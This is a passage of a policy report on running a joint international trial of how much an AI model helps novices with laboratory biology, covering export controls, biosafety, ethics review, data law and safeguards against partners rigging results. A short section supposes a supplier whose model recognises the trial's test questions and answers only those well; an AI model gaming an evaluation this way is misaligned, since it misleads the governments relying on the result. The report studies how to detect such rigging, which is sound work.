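A joint trial like the one sketched above would send task sheets, marking guides, reference samples, chat transcripts and access to an AI model between countries. Export controls can apply to all of these because they cover knowledge as well as goods. If the tasks use harmless organisms and published methods, most of the sharing would probably not need a licence. Controls on access to the model are the hardest to predict. In June 2026, the US government used a single letter to bar all foreigners from two of the most advanced models.

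### How export controls cover knowledge

Governments keep lists of items that could help someone make weapons, and exporters need a licence to send those items to some or all countries. The lists cover materials, equipment and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Even short instructions for producing a listed pathogen can count as technology.

In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Emailing listed technology to a laboratory in Tokyo is an export. Explaining it to a Japanese student in Boston is a "deemed export", which the EAR treat as an export to the student's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the US don't count as foreign. A joint trial could therefore need licences for foreign novices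 at its American site even if the technology never left that site.

The EAR does not apply to published information, which includes anything in books, journals or open websites that readers can freely pass on. It also exempts technology that results from fundamental research, as long as the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. This exemption does not extend to controlled technology that someone supplies so that the research can begin.

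The controls on biological weapons cover more than the listed items. Exporters need a licence for anything subject to the EAR if they know that someone will use it to make such weapons. Americans also need a licence to support a biological weapons programme anywhere in the world, even with items that the EAR do not cover. A trial that measures risk is not a weapons programme, but American staff at any site could break the rule by ignoring clear signs that a partner was passing material to one, because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

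National export control lists for biology are similar because of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments that dates from 1985. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemicals and equipment, then write them into their own laws. All of the Network's ten members but Kenya and Singapore belong to it, and Singapore controls much the same items.

The five jurisdictions below all control the electronic transfer of listed technology to other countries. They differ on sharing at home and on research.

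| | Main law | Sharing listed technology at home with a foreigner | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | EAR | Counts as an export | Results intended for publication without restrictions |
| EU | Regulation 2021/821 | Rules on technical assistance cover temporary visitors if there is a weapons concern | Basic research with no specific practical aim |
| UK | Export Control Order 2008 | Mostly free, unless there is a concern about weapons use abroad | Basic research with no specific practical aim |
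| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Covers non-residents and, since 2022, residents under strong foreign influence | Basic research into natural phenomena |
| Australia | Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 | Covered since the 2024 amendments, with exceptions for many partner countries | Research meant for disclosure, with no security restrictions |

Under the EU regulation, technical assistance includes training, advice and passing on skills, even by telephone. A provider needs authorisation if the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have warned that it may be used for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A provider who already knows this must tell the authorities. The rule exempts assistance given in several partner countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Australia.

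A joint trial that published everything could qualify for the US exemption for fundamental research. It could still fail the British and European test for research exemptions, because its aim, helping governments make decisions, is practical. All five jurisdictions exempt information that is already public, so organisers would be safer building the tasks from published methods than relying on the trial's status as research.

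### Instructions, samples and transcripts

A task sheet that sets a goal but gives no protocol, as in Cambridge, contains almost no technology. The marking guide is more sensitive because graders need a list of the essential steps and common mistakes to tell a feasible plan from an unfeasible one, and such a list is close to a set of instructions. A joint trial should therefore give the marking guide priority for legal review.

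Export controls can still apply to a trial that uses a harmless organism. Technology required to produce a listed agent stays controlled even when someone applies it to an unlisted one, and designers choose stand-ins because working with them resembles working with something dangerous. Routine methods should still be free to share, since textbooks and journals have published them, but an unpublished trick that makes a method work better on a listed virus might not be.

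The lists also cover some genetic material, so organisers would have to check the DNA as well as the organism that carries it. The biological equipment lists include large fermenters and some DNA synthesisers, but not pipettes or ordinary incubators. Each site can avoid most of these problems by buying its own supplies, but the shared reference samples would still have to cross borders and would also need biosafety permits.

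Transcripts are harder to clear because nobody knows beforehand what they will contain. With the safety classifiers off, a participant could stray from the task and get an answer about a listed agent. Sending that transcript to an analyst abroad could count as an export. The heaviest user in Cambridge used 1.4 million tokens, or about a million words, which would take a reviewer around 70 hours to read. Each site would probably have to screen transcripts with software, have an expert check what it flagged, and send the central team counts and short extracts rather than full records.

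The secure preregistration service that Vaccaro and colleagues propose has the same problem. If an American researcher deposits a protocol containing listed technology and a foreign reviewer reads it, that is an export, no matter how secure the server is.

### Weights and hosted access

The US has treated handing over a model's weights differently from letting people use the model on the company's servers, and it has changed its position on both.

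In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, except those with published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Exporting the covered weights would have required a licence for every destination, and BIS would normally have refused applications outside a group of favoured countries that included the UK and Japan but not Singapore. BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the government's stated reasons for the wider rule included chemical and biological weapons, so the control targeted roughly the danger that an uplift trial measures.

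The Trump administration never enforced 4E091, the control on model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the wider rule, but the rule formally remained in effect for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury described companies making their own judgments about the risk of ignoring it, and a senator asked Congress's chief auditor whether a press release could set it aside. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027. At the end of 2026, the US had no standing control aimed specifically at model weights.

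Hosted access once looked simpler because BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no technology or source code reached the user. Then, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, calls the order unprecedented. The department's letter did not identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly needed to make. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its drafters doubted BIS already had it.

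The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Access to Fable returned the next day. An eight-week trial that relied on Fable would have lost access for 19 days, about a third of its length.

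The withdrawal ended the requirement but did not settle whether the government had the power to impose it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. The institutes running a joint trial could therefore read every published rule, conclude that hosted access needs no licence, and still lose access to the model the next day.

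The November rule does not resolve this, because it concerns access to chips rather than to models. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that advice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides companies headquartered in China and some other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply. A few hundred novices would probably use far less.

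The earlier advice on remote access also leaves a gap for AI models, because it covered users who received no technology. A chatbot sends its users text, which could include instructions for producing a listed agent. If a server in California sends such instructions to a novice in Tokyo, that answer might be an export even if giving the novice access to the model is not. No published ruling appears to address this, and the question is more likely to matter when the model's classifiers are off.

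Governments can also restrict access without export law. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also quotes the institute's director saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release. The administration had reversed its request by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The UK has the closest testing relationship with American companies of any foreign government, so Singapore or Kenya should not expect easier access.

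### A trial in the US, UK, Singapore and Japan

Suppose the institutes of these four countries each run a site where novices grow harmless cells and assemble DNA that contains no sequence from a listed pathogen, and an American company hosts the model. No licensing authority has ruled on such a trial, so the answers below are inferences from the general rules.

| Step | Licence needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
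| Institutes exchange task sheets and marking guides | Probably not | Published methods and unlisted organisms |
| Foreign novices work at the American site | Probably not | The deemed-export rule only matters if the technology needs a licence |
| Sites buy their own cells, DNA and basic equipment | Probably not | Little or nothing crosses a border |
| The US sends a large fermenter | Probably for Singapore, not for the UK or Japan | The US exempts Australia Group members from this control |
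| Sites send transcripts to a central team | Possibly | Some answers may contain listed technology |
| Foreign sites connect to the hosted model | Probably not, but the US could require one overnight | The June 2026 order |
| The company sends the weights to Singapore | Possibly | The weights control has gone, but the government could issue another letter |

Hosting model weights in Singapore poses a further difficulty, because exporters have needed a licence since November 2026 to send advanced American chips there, with an exception for certain US-related parties. A Singaporean site that wanted to run a large model itself would do best to use chips it already had.

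A joint trial would need more licences if its tasks moved towards listed agents. The US requires a licence to send technology for producing a listed pathogen to any country, including close allies. Foreign participants and graders at the American site would need licences too. The other three institutes would need permission from their own governments to share such material. If each institute sent its part of the protocol to the other three, there would be twelve transfers. A central office that collected the material and sent it out would cut this to six, but the country hosting the office would hold everyone's sensitive work.

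### Why secrecy can make sharing harder

Even if the tasks are harmless, export controls may apply if the institutes agree to keep some results secret. Secrecy is sensible, because results that show where an AI helped people most also show a malicious user where to start. But the US research exemption depends on freedom to publish. Once researchers accept a restriction for security reasons, their unpublished findings no longer qualify, and foreign partners may need a licence to read results from their own trial. The Australian exemption has a similar condition.

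Losing the exemption would matter little if the findings contained no listed technology. An institute could still share with most countries a secret but ordinary observation, such as how often novices contaminated their cells. The loss would matter most when the findings are dangerous enough to keep secret. An institute that promises not to publish a sensitive result can therefore lose the right to share it with its partners.

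The institutes could avoid this problem by committing in advance to publish every pass rate, and withholding only task details and transcript extracts. A result such as "thirteen per cent succeeded with the AI and seven per cent without it" is not technology under any of these laws, because nobody can make anything with it. The EAR also let researchers voluntarily submit work to US government review before publication, and the research keeps its status for any release that complies with the outcome. Foreign institutes might reasonably dislike that arrangement, since it lets one government review the results first.

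### If a Chinese institute joined

Many unlisted items can go from the US to China without a licence, so a harmless and fully published task might not need one. But exporters would also have to check whether the partner is on BIS's Entity List, which names organisations that can't be sent certain items without a licence, even if others can receive them freely. In 2021 BIS added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes, so some of China's best-qualified biodefence scientists would be among the hardest to include.

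Hosted access would be even harder. One legal ground for the June order was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. A US company would be reckless to give a Chinese government institute access to a leading model with its classifiers turned off without written approval, even if the older advisory opinions allow it.

China is also tightening its controls. On 16 October 2026, Announcement No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope as still unsettled five days later. But exporters of the proposed technologies already have to register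 before transferring ownership or licensing use abroad, and must disclose the recipient, destination and intended use.

China's draft export controls would ban the export of specified technology for genetically modifying pathogens or giving them new abilities, according to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Because this would be a ban rather than a licensing rule, a Chinese institute could not contribute that technology to a joint trial even if every other government agreed. The draft would hardly affect a trial that used a harmless task.

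China is drafting a control on AI models similar to the one the US has just abandoned. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026) explains that exporting a model's weights and other core technology could require a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters or met a world-leading standard. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and some model services, and it offers automatic licences for cross-border research. A joint trial might benefit from all of these provisions, but it can't rely on them until China adopts the final list.

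### Routes through the rules

The most direct route is for governments to license the trial. Each licensing authority would approve a list of named sites, people, materials and models for the trial's full length. The second June letter is a small precedent, since it exempted chosen partners and their foreign employees. But no joint licence binds several countries, so the trial could not start until the slowest authority had approved it. US rules allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, long enough for the leading models to change, so a licence would have to cover a class of models rather than one version. More seriously, governments can revoke licences, so in a trial meant to inform a conditional halt, the country with the most to lose could block the evidence.

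Alternatively, each country could write its own task to a common level of difficulty and share only pass rates, so that no sensitive instructions cross a border. It would be hard to prove that the tasks were equally difficult. If three of 30 unaided novices pass a pilot, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points would take roughly 380 unaided people per country, more than a whole site has in the three-country design above. Using different tasks would also increase variation between sites. And since no country could inspect another's task, each could suspect the others of choosing one that suited them.

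One country could also host everything and let the others connect remotely. This keeps the model weights in the host country and makes it easier to log who sees what. It does much less to prevent exports of knowledge, because under US rules a foreigner who reads listed technology on a screen has received it. Novices also can't do laboratory work remotely, so foreign participants would have to travel or the trial would have to settle for written plans. The host could also end the other countries' access. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the French president warned the US about this kind of power over AI models.

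An open-weight model avoids much of the uncertainty, because the US exempts published weights from export controls, every site can keep an identical copy, and no government can withdraw a file that others have already downloaded. One candidate is the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which the US institute judged in July 2026 to be comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. But a trial of an open model cannot show what the newest closed systems add, and a halt would stop the training of those systems. An open model would still be useful in a third arm, because the trial would then produce a result even if a government switched off the main model halfway through.

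## How do national biosafety and research-ethics rules limit a shared protocol?

Once export rules allow a joint trial's material and information to cross borders, each site must still satisfy its own country's rules on laboratory work and on research with people. A wet-lab trial generally must pass three reviews: a biosafety review to protect staff and the public from the organisms, an ethics review to protect the participants, and a misuse review to consider whether the work could help someone cause harm. For a harmless task, biosafety approval should be fairly quick in the five countries compared below. European data law, rules on supervising novices and disagreements between ethics boards are more likely to change what the trial measures.

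### The three approvals in Cambridge

The Cambridge trial took place in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four containment levels, which is meant for moderate hazards such as human cells that might carry an infection. Hong and colleagues required everyone to complete online and in-person safety training before starting. They also had an institutional biosafety committee, the local panel that reviews such work in the US.

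The tasks were kept safe partly by being unconnected, so their products could not be combined into anything dangerous. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the final exercise used an unrelated molecule.

A single ethics board, run by the American company Advarra, approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent, and anyone who withdrew kept their pay for the hours they had worked.

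For the third approval, the researchers set up an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. American law does not appear to have required this, since the trial was privately funded and used harmless organisms. Misuse rules mostly concern the organism, but the most sensitive product of an uplift trial is the record of where an AI helped people. A trial with a harmless virus could therefore pass every formal misuse review without anyone examining its transcripts. A joint trial would need a board like this even where no law requires one.

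### One harmless task in five countries

The virus task in Cambridge is a good test of how much national rules differ. Participants used cultured human cells to make a viral vector, a virus altered so that it can carry a gene into a cell but cannot replicate. The vector was based on adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is not known to cause disease, and carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein.

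In the US, the basic rules are the *NIH Guidelines*, which specify safe practices for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. They bind institutions that receive money for such work from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Private laboratories can often ignore them, but not in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a local ordinance has applied them to everyone since the 1970s. In Britain, Germany and Japan, national law covers this work regardless of who funds it.

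The vector and the cells can also fall into different risk classes. The University of Virginia's *AAV Guidelines* note that NIH puts AAV vectors in the lowest risk group, but the university handles all human cells at level 2. Iowa State University's *Guidance on Biosafety Level Designation for Adeno Associated Virus Vectors* (2023) likewise requires level 2 for vectors made in human cell lines. In Germany, the whole task would usually be level 1.

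No regulator has ruled on an uplift trial, so the table applies each country's general rules to this task. The class always depends on the site's own risk assessment.

| | Main rules | Usual class | Notification or permit | Waiting time | Can novices work unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | *NIH Guidelines* | Vector in risk group 1; human cells at level 2 | Biosafety committee; no federal permit | Set by the committee | Without technical help, yes; the lead researcher is responsible for safety |
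| UK | Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 | Class 1 | One notification of the premises to the Health and Safety Executive | Until it acknowledges the notification, normally within 10 working days | No set qualification, but the site must provide training and supervision |
| Germany | Genetic Engineering Act | Safety level 1 | Notification before the first work at a site | None once the authority has the notification | No, a qualified project leader must direct or supervise |
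| Japan | Cartagena Act | Usually P1, the lowest level | Institution's own review; usually no ministerial confirmation | Set by the institution | Access only for people who know what the experiment involves |
| Singapore | National biosafety guidelines for research on genetically modified organisms | Usually level 2, because of the human cells | Biosafety committee, which decides whether the national advisory committee is involved | Set by the committee | The lead researcher must train and supervise |

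A British or German site that put the task one class higher, and had never done work of that class, would normally have to wait 45 days before starting. Organisers who applied two or three months ahead could probably start all five sites together. Work with a dangerous virus, however, would need explicit permission in Britain and Germany, and no responsible laboratory would let novices do it.

The last column matters more for the trial. The Cambridge participants worked without technical instruction by design, but that is different from having nobody responsible for their safety. All five countries would probably accept novices who had completed safety training and were supervised by a qualified person, but none offers an obvious way to let members of the public work in the laboratory unsupervised.

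Every site would therefore need safety supervisors who can stop people without teaching them. This is difficult because telling someone to move an open flask into a safety cabinet prevents a hazard but also corrects the person's technique. The organisers could give supervisors a short script and have them log every intervention. If one site's supervisors stepped in three times as often as another's, the analysts would at least know that the two sites had not run quite the same experiment.

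NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduced a draft biosafety policy that will replace the American guidelines once it is final. The comment period ended on 19 October, and an earlier NIH (2026) timeline put the final version in autumn 2026. An American site could win approval under the old rules and become subject to the new ones before its participants arrive.

### The American policy on dangerous research

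The US has also rewritten its rules on research that could be misused. An executive order in May 2025 halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. Within days, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the previous policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The replacement policy followed fourteen months later.

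The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent body reviews experiments that only might lead to such an outcome, and aims to respond within 90 days. These experiments remain suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is working. Research institutions must set up their own review panels by mid-January 2027.

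Making a harmless vector almost certainly falls outside the ban, but a joint trial would still have to do the paperwork. The Cambridge trial was privately funded, but if the US national institute paid for a site, the lead researcher would have to attest in writing that the work was not dangerous gain-of-function research. A university that takes any federal life-sciences money must check all its life-sciences research against the definitions, including privately funded projects. An institution that violates the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious university might turn the trial away simply because having novices work with viruses looks bad.

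The policy is stricter for sites abroad. Before funding a site there, an American agency must judge whether the foreign institution meets American biosafety standards. Governments could avoid this check by each paying for its own site, which they would probably prefer anyway.

A Chinese site would be much harder to include because US federal money cannot support life-sciences research conducted in a "country of concern", and the 2025 executive order names China as an example. Moving the trial to computers would not solve this, because the exemption for purely computational research does not apply when an entity of concern takes part. If China funded its own site, American money would not pay for research in China, but the agency would still need a legal opinion on whether the trial as a whole "involved" a Chinese entity. The definition covers only research outside the US, so Chinese scientists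 could apparently work on or observe a trial in Boston without triggering this ban, though export controls might still apply.

### Ordering synthetic DNA

The Cambridge researchers let each participant choose from 17 ready-made pieces of DNA. Laboratories usually order such pieces from companies that make DNA to a written sequence. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued new rules for these purchases. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit NTI, explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027.

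A harmless vector should pass this screening, so the effect on a simple trial would be small. The organisers would order everything centrally and allow extra time. Sites in other countries could buy from the same certified supplier, which would also mean that every participant worked with identical DNA.

The rules would limit the protocol if governments wanted a more realistic trial. A real novice has to obtain materials, which the Cambridge trial left out. Participants who placed their own orders would have to pass customer checks, and an odd order could be reported to the FBI. The organisers could build a mock shop, but it would not show whether real suppliers stop people.

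Critics quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, think the policy leaves large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers and exempts very short pieces from screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the US and does not cover machines already in use. NIST, the parent body of the American AI institute, is responsible for verifying screening tools but has no guaranteed funding for this work. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, written before the policy came out, was more hopeful about its reach, arguing that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American screening without any treaty.

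### Several ethics boards, one protocol

Ethics review is harder to share than biosafety review, because ethics boards judge the protocol itself. US federal rules require a single board for most federally funded studies with several American sites, but the requirement does not cover sites abroad. Japan's guidelines for medical and life-science research expect one committee to review a study for all its Japanese sites. No general arrangement lets one board approve a study for sites in Boston, Berlin and Tokyo.

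If each of five boards independently has an 80% chance of approving a protocol within two months, the chance that all five do so is 33%. Each board may also ask for changes, which the other four then have to review.

Amendments are a worse problem, because they come up while the trial is running. In Cambridge, the researchers eased a rule on the second day when too few people were passing the warm-up. If one of five boards took two weeks to approve such a change, the participants it oversees would spend a quarter of an eight-week trial under different rules from the others. The protocol should therefore list likely changes and what would trigger each one, so that the boards can approve them before the trial starts.

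Boards may also disagree about pay. Some might see a completion bonus, like the one in Cambridge, as pressure on participants to stay when they want to leave. Others might object to a low wage for eight weeks of four-hour sessions, five days a week. Paying for attendance alone, as in the three-country design above, is probably the easiest rule for several boards to accept.

The Cambridge paper mentions no security checks on participants, but governments that give novices a model without its safety classifiers may well want them. The consent form would have to explain what the check covers, who sees the result and what happens to people who fail. In the EU, consent would not be enough for a criminal-record check, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process data on convictions only under official control or where a specific law permits it.

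Background checks made before random assignment would narrow the group that the result describes, though they would not bias the comparison between the two arms. People with criminal records and recent migrants would be less likely to get in, and some volunteers would withdraw rather than let a security service look into them. If one country vetted its participants and another did not, the organisers would have recruited two different populations. A light check at every site, limited to identity and a signed declaration, would be fairer and easier to match across countries. It would do little to stop a determined liar, but the harmless task already limits what such a person could gain.

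### Chat logs under European data law

Chat logs are among the most useful data from an uplift trial and the hardest to share lawfully. Under the GDPR, replacing a participant's name with a code does not by itself make a log anonymous, because someone holds the key linking codes to names. People also tell chatbots about their studies, friends and health. In Cambridge, monitoring software also tracked which applications and documents people used, and for how long.

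The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the EU. The European Commission has recognised British and Japanese law as giving adequate protection, so a German site could send logs to London or Tokyo fairly easily. It has not recognised Singapore's, so the sites would need a standard contract and an assessment of local surveillance law. For the US, the Commission's decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which government agencies cannot join. A German site could therefore send logs to some American companies more easily than to the American AI institute. A binding agreement between public bodies could permit transfers to the institute, but the two governments would have to negotiate it first.

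Some data leaves the EU during the trial itself, such as when a participant in Berlin types a question to a model running in California. The company hosting the model needs a lawful basis to receive the text, and the organisers should bar the company from training on the conversations.

If governments own the evidence jointly, European rules would probably apply to most of it. A European institute that helps decide how the trial uses personal data becomes a joint controller, legally responsible along with its partners. The GDPR would then cover its handling of data from the Boston and Singapore sites as well.

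Participants' rights over their data can also affect the statistics. If the organisers rely on consent as their legal basis, a participant who withdraws it may be able to have their records deleted. The 25 Cambridge participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures in the main analysis. If a European site had to delete such records while other sites counted them, its success rates would look too high in both arms. Public institutes can usually use research in the public interest as their legal basis instead, which makes it easier to keep the outcome of someone who leaves. Participants would still give separate ethical consent to take part.

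The simplest solution is to keep the logs at the site where participants produced them. Each site would run the same analysis program on its own logs and share only totals, such as how many people asked about a given step. Properly anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR and are easier to clear for export. But nobody could read logs from all the countries side by side, so analysts would miss patterns that the program was not written to detect.

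### When the strictest country writes the protocol

Sites in a joint trial have to match on anything that changes how much the AI helps, so the strictest national rule can easily become the rule for every site. Often this does little harm. A German site could do the vector task in a level 2 laboratory even though German law would accept level 1, because the extra containment affects both arms equally.

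Safety training interferes more with the trial, because it overlaps with what the trial measures. Cell culture depends on sterile technique, and a safety course teaches people to handle open containers, cabinets and waste correctly. In Cambridge, 55.3% of the control arm and 68.8% of the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture after the standard course. Suppose one country required a longer course, all sites adopted it, and it helped a third of the people who would otherwise have failed in each arm succeed. Success would rise to 70.2% without the AI and 79.2% with it. The uplift would fall from 13.5 percentage points to 9.0, and a trial with 90% power would need about 395 people per arm instead of 217.

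Safety training would also make the result less useful. A government worried about untrained people wants to know what an AI adds for them, but the more the organisers teach participants for safety, the more the trial measures what an AI adds to a laboratory course.

Strict rules can also add up. Suppose Germany requires a qualified supervisor, an American university insists on biosafety level 2, a British board rejects bonuses, and a Japanese board wants the safety classifiers left on. Each demand is reasonable, and the trial would still be usable under the first three. But with the classifiers on, it would measure what an ordinary customer gets instead of what the model can do. Governments should agree early on a few features that no site may change, and be ready to leave a country out of the laboratory work if it cannot accept them. The most important are probably control-arm access, classifier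 settings and the limit on technical help.

### Ways around the differences

Some countries could run only the computer-based part. They would need ethics approval but no biosafety permit or laboratory, which would make it much easier for a country like Kenya to join. Written tasks can also come closer to a real threat, because nobody makes anything, although the marking guides would then be more sensitive. But the organisers could not average the written results with the laboratory ones.

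If five countries each recruited 140 people and only two ran the laboratory tasks, the laboratory result would rest on 280 people. The trial would then have about 59% power to detect a doubling from the Cambridge baseline, compared with about 90% if all 700 did laboratory work. The two laboratory sites would have to recruit more people to make up for this. They could also ask participants to write a plan before starting in the laboratory, which would help show how well written results predict physical ones, and so how much weight to give the other three countries' results.

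A single host laboratory would solve more of the legal problems. The trial would need only one biosafety approval and one set of equipment, and the host country's supervision rules would apply to everyone. Ethics review might not be reduced as much, because boards in the participants' home countries may want to review recruitment there. Taking part for an hourly wage could also count as work under immigration rules, so an ordinary visitor visa might not be enough.

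Travel and housing would use up the savings from running the trial at a single host laboratory. In the earlier illustrative budget, one site with 700 people cost about $4.8 million and five separate sites cost $9.2 million. If 560 of the 700 came from abroad and each cost $8,000 to transport and house for eight weeks, the single site would cost about $9.3 million. The foreign participants would also be unusual in being able and willing to leave home and spend two months in a laboratory. Someone from Nairobi staying in Boston would use Boston's internet and have to work in English, so the trial would reveal little about uplift in Kenya.

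Sending observers instead of participants costs much less. A host laboratory could recruit locally and let each partner government send two or three scientists to watch the random assignment, sample handling and instrument readings. The observers would need the same safety training as everyone else, and participants would have to consent to being watched. In Cambridge the two arms worked in separate spaces, so anyone who walked through the laboratory would know which participants had the AI. Observers of the laboratory work therefore could not also grade the results. The result would apply only to local novices, but scientists from several governments would have watched the laboratory produce it.

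The least convincing option is for each country to choose a task that its own rules allow and match the tasks for difficulty. A country that would not let novices handle human cells might have them work with bacteria, as at Los Alamos. Matching the tasks would require large pilots, and it is doubtful that an AI helps equally with tasks that are equally hard without one. In Cambridge, DNA assembly and virus production were both hard for the control arm, but the LLM arm did slightly worse than the control arm on the first and better on the second. Chance could explain both differences, though the models' frequent errors in DNA assembly suggest a real one. If two countries each used one of these tasks, they might report opposite results about the same model without either making a mistake.

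## How could governments that distrust each other share one protocol and its result?

If two countries can report opposite results about the same model without either making a mistake, each may suspect the other of skewing its result on purpose. A shared protocol rules out some innocent explanations for the disagreement, but a government that dislikes the result can still claim that a partner cheated. The Network's joint exercises mostly needed safeguards against carelessness, but a trial that might halt an industry needs safeguards that work even when a partner is dishonest.

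### What a suspicious government could allege

| What a partner might rig | To lower measured uplift | To raise it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick one that nearly everybody or nearly nobody completes | Pick one where written instructions help most | Shared pilot; random choice among approved versions |
| Participants | Admit people with hidden laboratory experience | Admit novices who are expert users of AI | Partners re-interview a random sample |
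| Elicitation | Give a poor course or a clumsy interface | Coach the AI arm on the task itself | The partner that expects the most uplift writes the course |
| Model version | Supply a weaker or more reluctant model | Supply one trained on the task | Replay participants' prompts on a reference copy |
| Grading | Grade so erratically that the arms look alike | Find out who had the AI and favour them | Split samples; dummy samples with known contents |
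| Analysis | Report the least favourable measure | Report the most favourable one | Preregistration; two separate teams |

Hiding an effect is easier than faking one. A weak model, a bad course, and control participants who secretly use chatbots all shrink the measured uplift, and sloppy work does the same without bad intent. A government that wants to keep training models therefore has more ways to get the result it wants than a government that wants a halt. A finding of no uplift also needs more proof that the trial could have detected uplift.

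Drug researchers have a similar problem when they test whether a new drug is as good as an old one, because a badly run trial can make any two drugs look alike. They sometimes add a placebo group to check that the trial can detect the effect of a drug already known to work. An uplift trial could use its written plans as the same kind of check. Earlier studies found large uplift on written tasks, so if the AI arm does no better even on the plans, something probably went wrong with the model or the training.

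Participants who hide their experience would distort some measures more than others. Suppose an AI doubles novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, but a tenth of the people at one site are secretly skilled and succeed 60% of the time with or without it. The site would report 11.9% and 17.9%. The uplift in percentage points falls only from 6.6 to 5.9, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If a partner re-interviewed 30 of the site's 252 participants at random, it would have about a 96% chance of meeting at least one of the 25 skilled participants. It would still have to recognise them, so the interview should include a practical exercise on which skilled people would find it hard to fake failure.

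The organisers could prepare several versions of the task, with the same steps but different DNA sequences, and draw one at random just before the start. This would stop a company from training its model on the exact answer. It wouldn't help if AI models are good or bad at that whole type of task, which the governments can judge only from a pilot they have all seen.

A rigged model is harder to detect, because a dishonest supplier might recognise the weekly test questions and have the model answer only those well. A better check would be to take random prompts that participants had typed, send them to a reference copy held by another government, and have experts compare the two sets of answers blind. If the reference copy answers 70% of such prompts correctly and the trial's model only 60%, about 500 prompts would be enough to detect the difference 95% of the time. But the developer may have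 the only copy of an unreleased model, leaving none to use as a reference.

The Cambridge trial shows how much the choice of analysis can matter even when everyone is honest. On the primary endpoint, people with LLMs did 0.79 times as well as people without them. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that borrowed information from the other tasks, and it gave an estimate of 1.32 for the same endpoint (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). Neither figure is wrong, and the researchers published both. But a government that could choose between them afterwards could pick whichever one supported the policy it preferred.

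### Drawing lots without trusting the drawer

Random assignment deserves the most care, because every comparison between the arms depends on it. The random numbers for the Cambridge trial came from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number every minute. Anyone can look up the numbers for the preregistered minutes, run the published program and check that it produces the assignments used in the trial.

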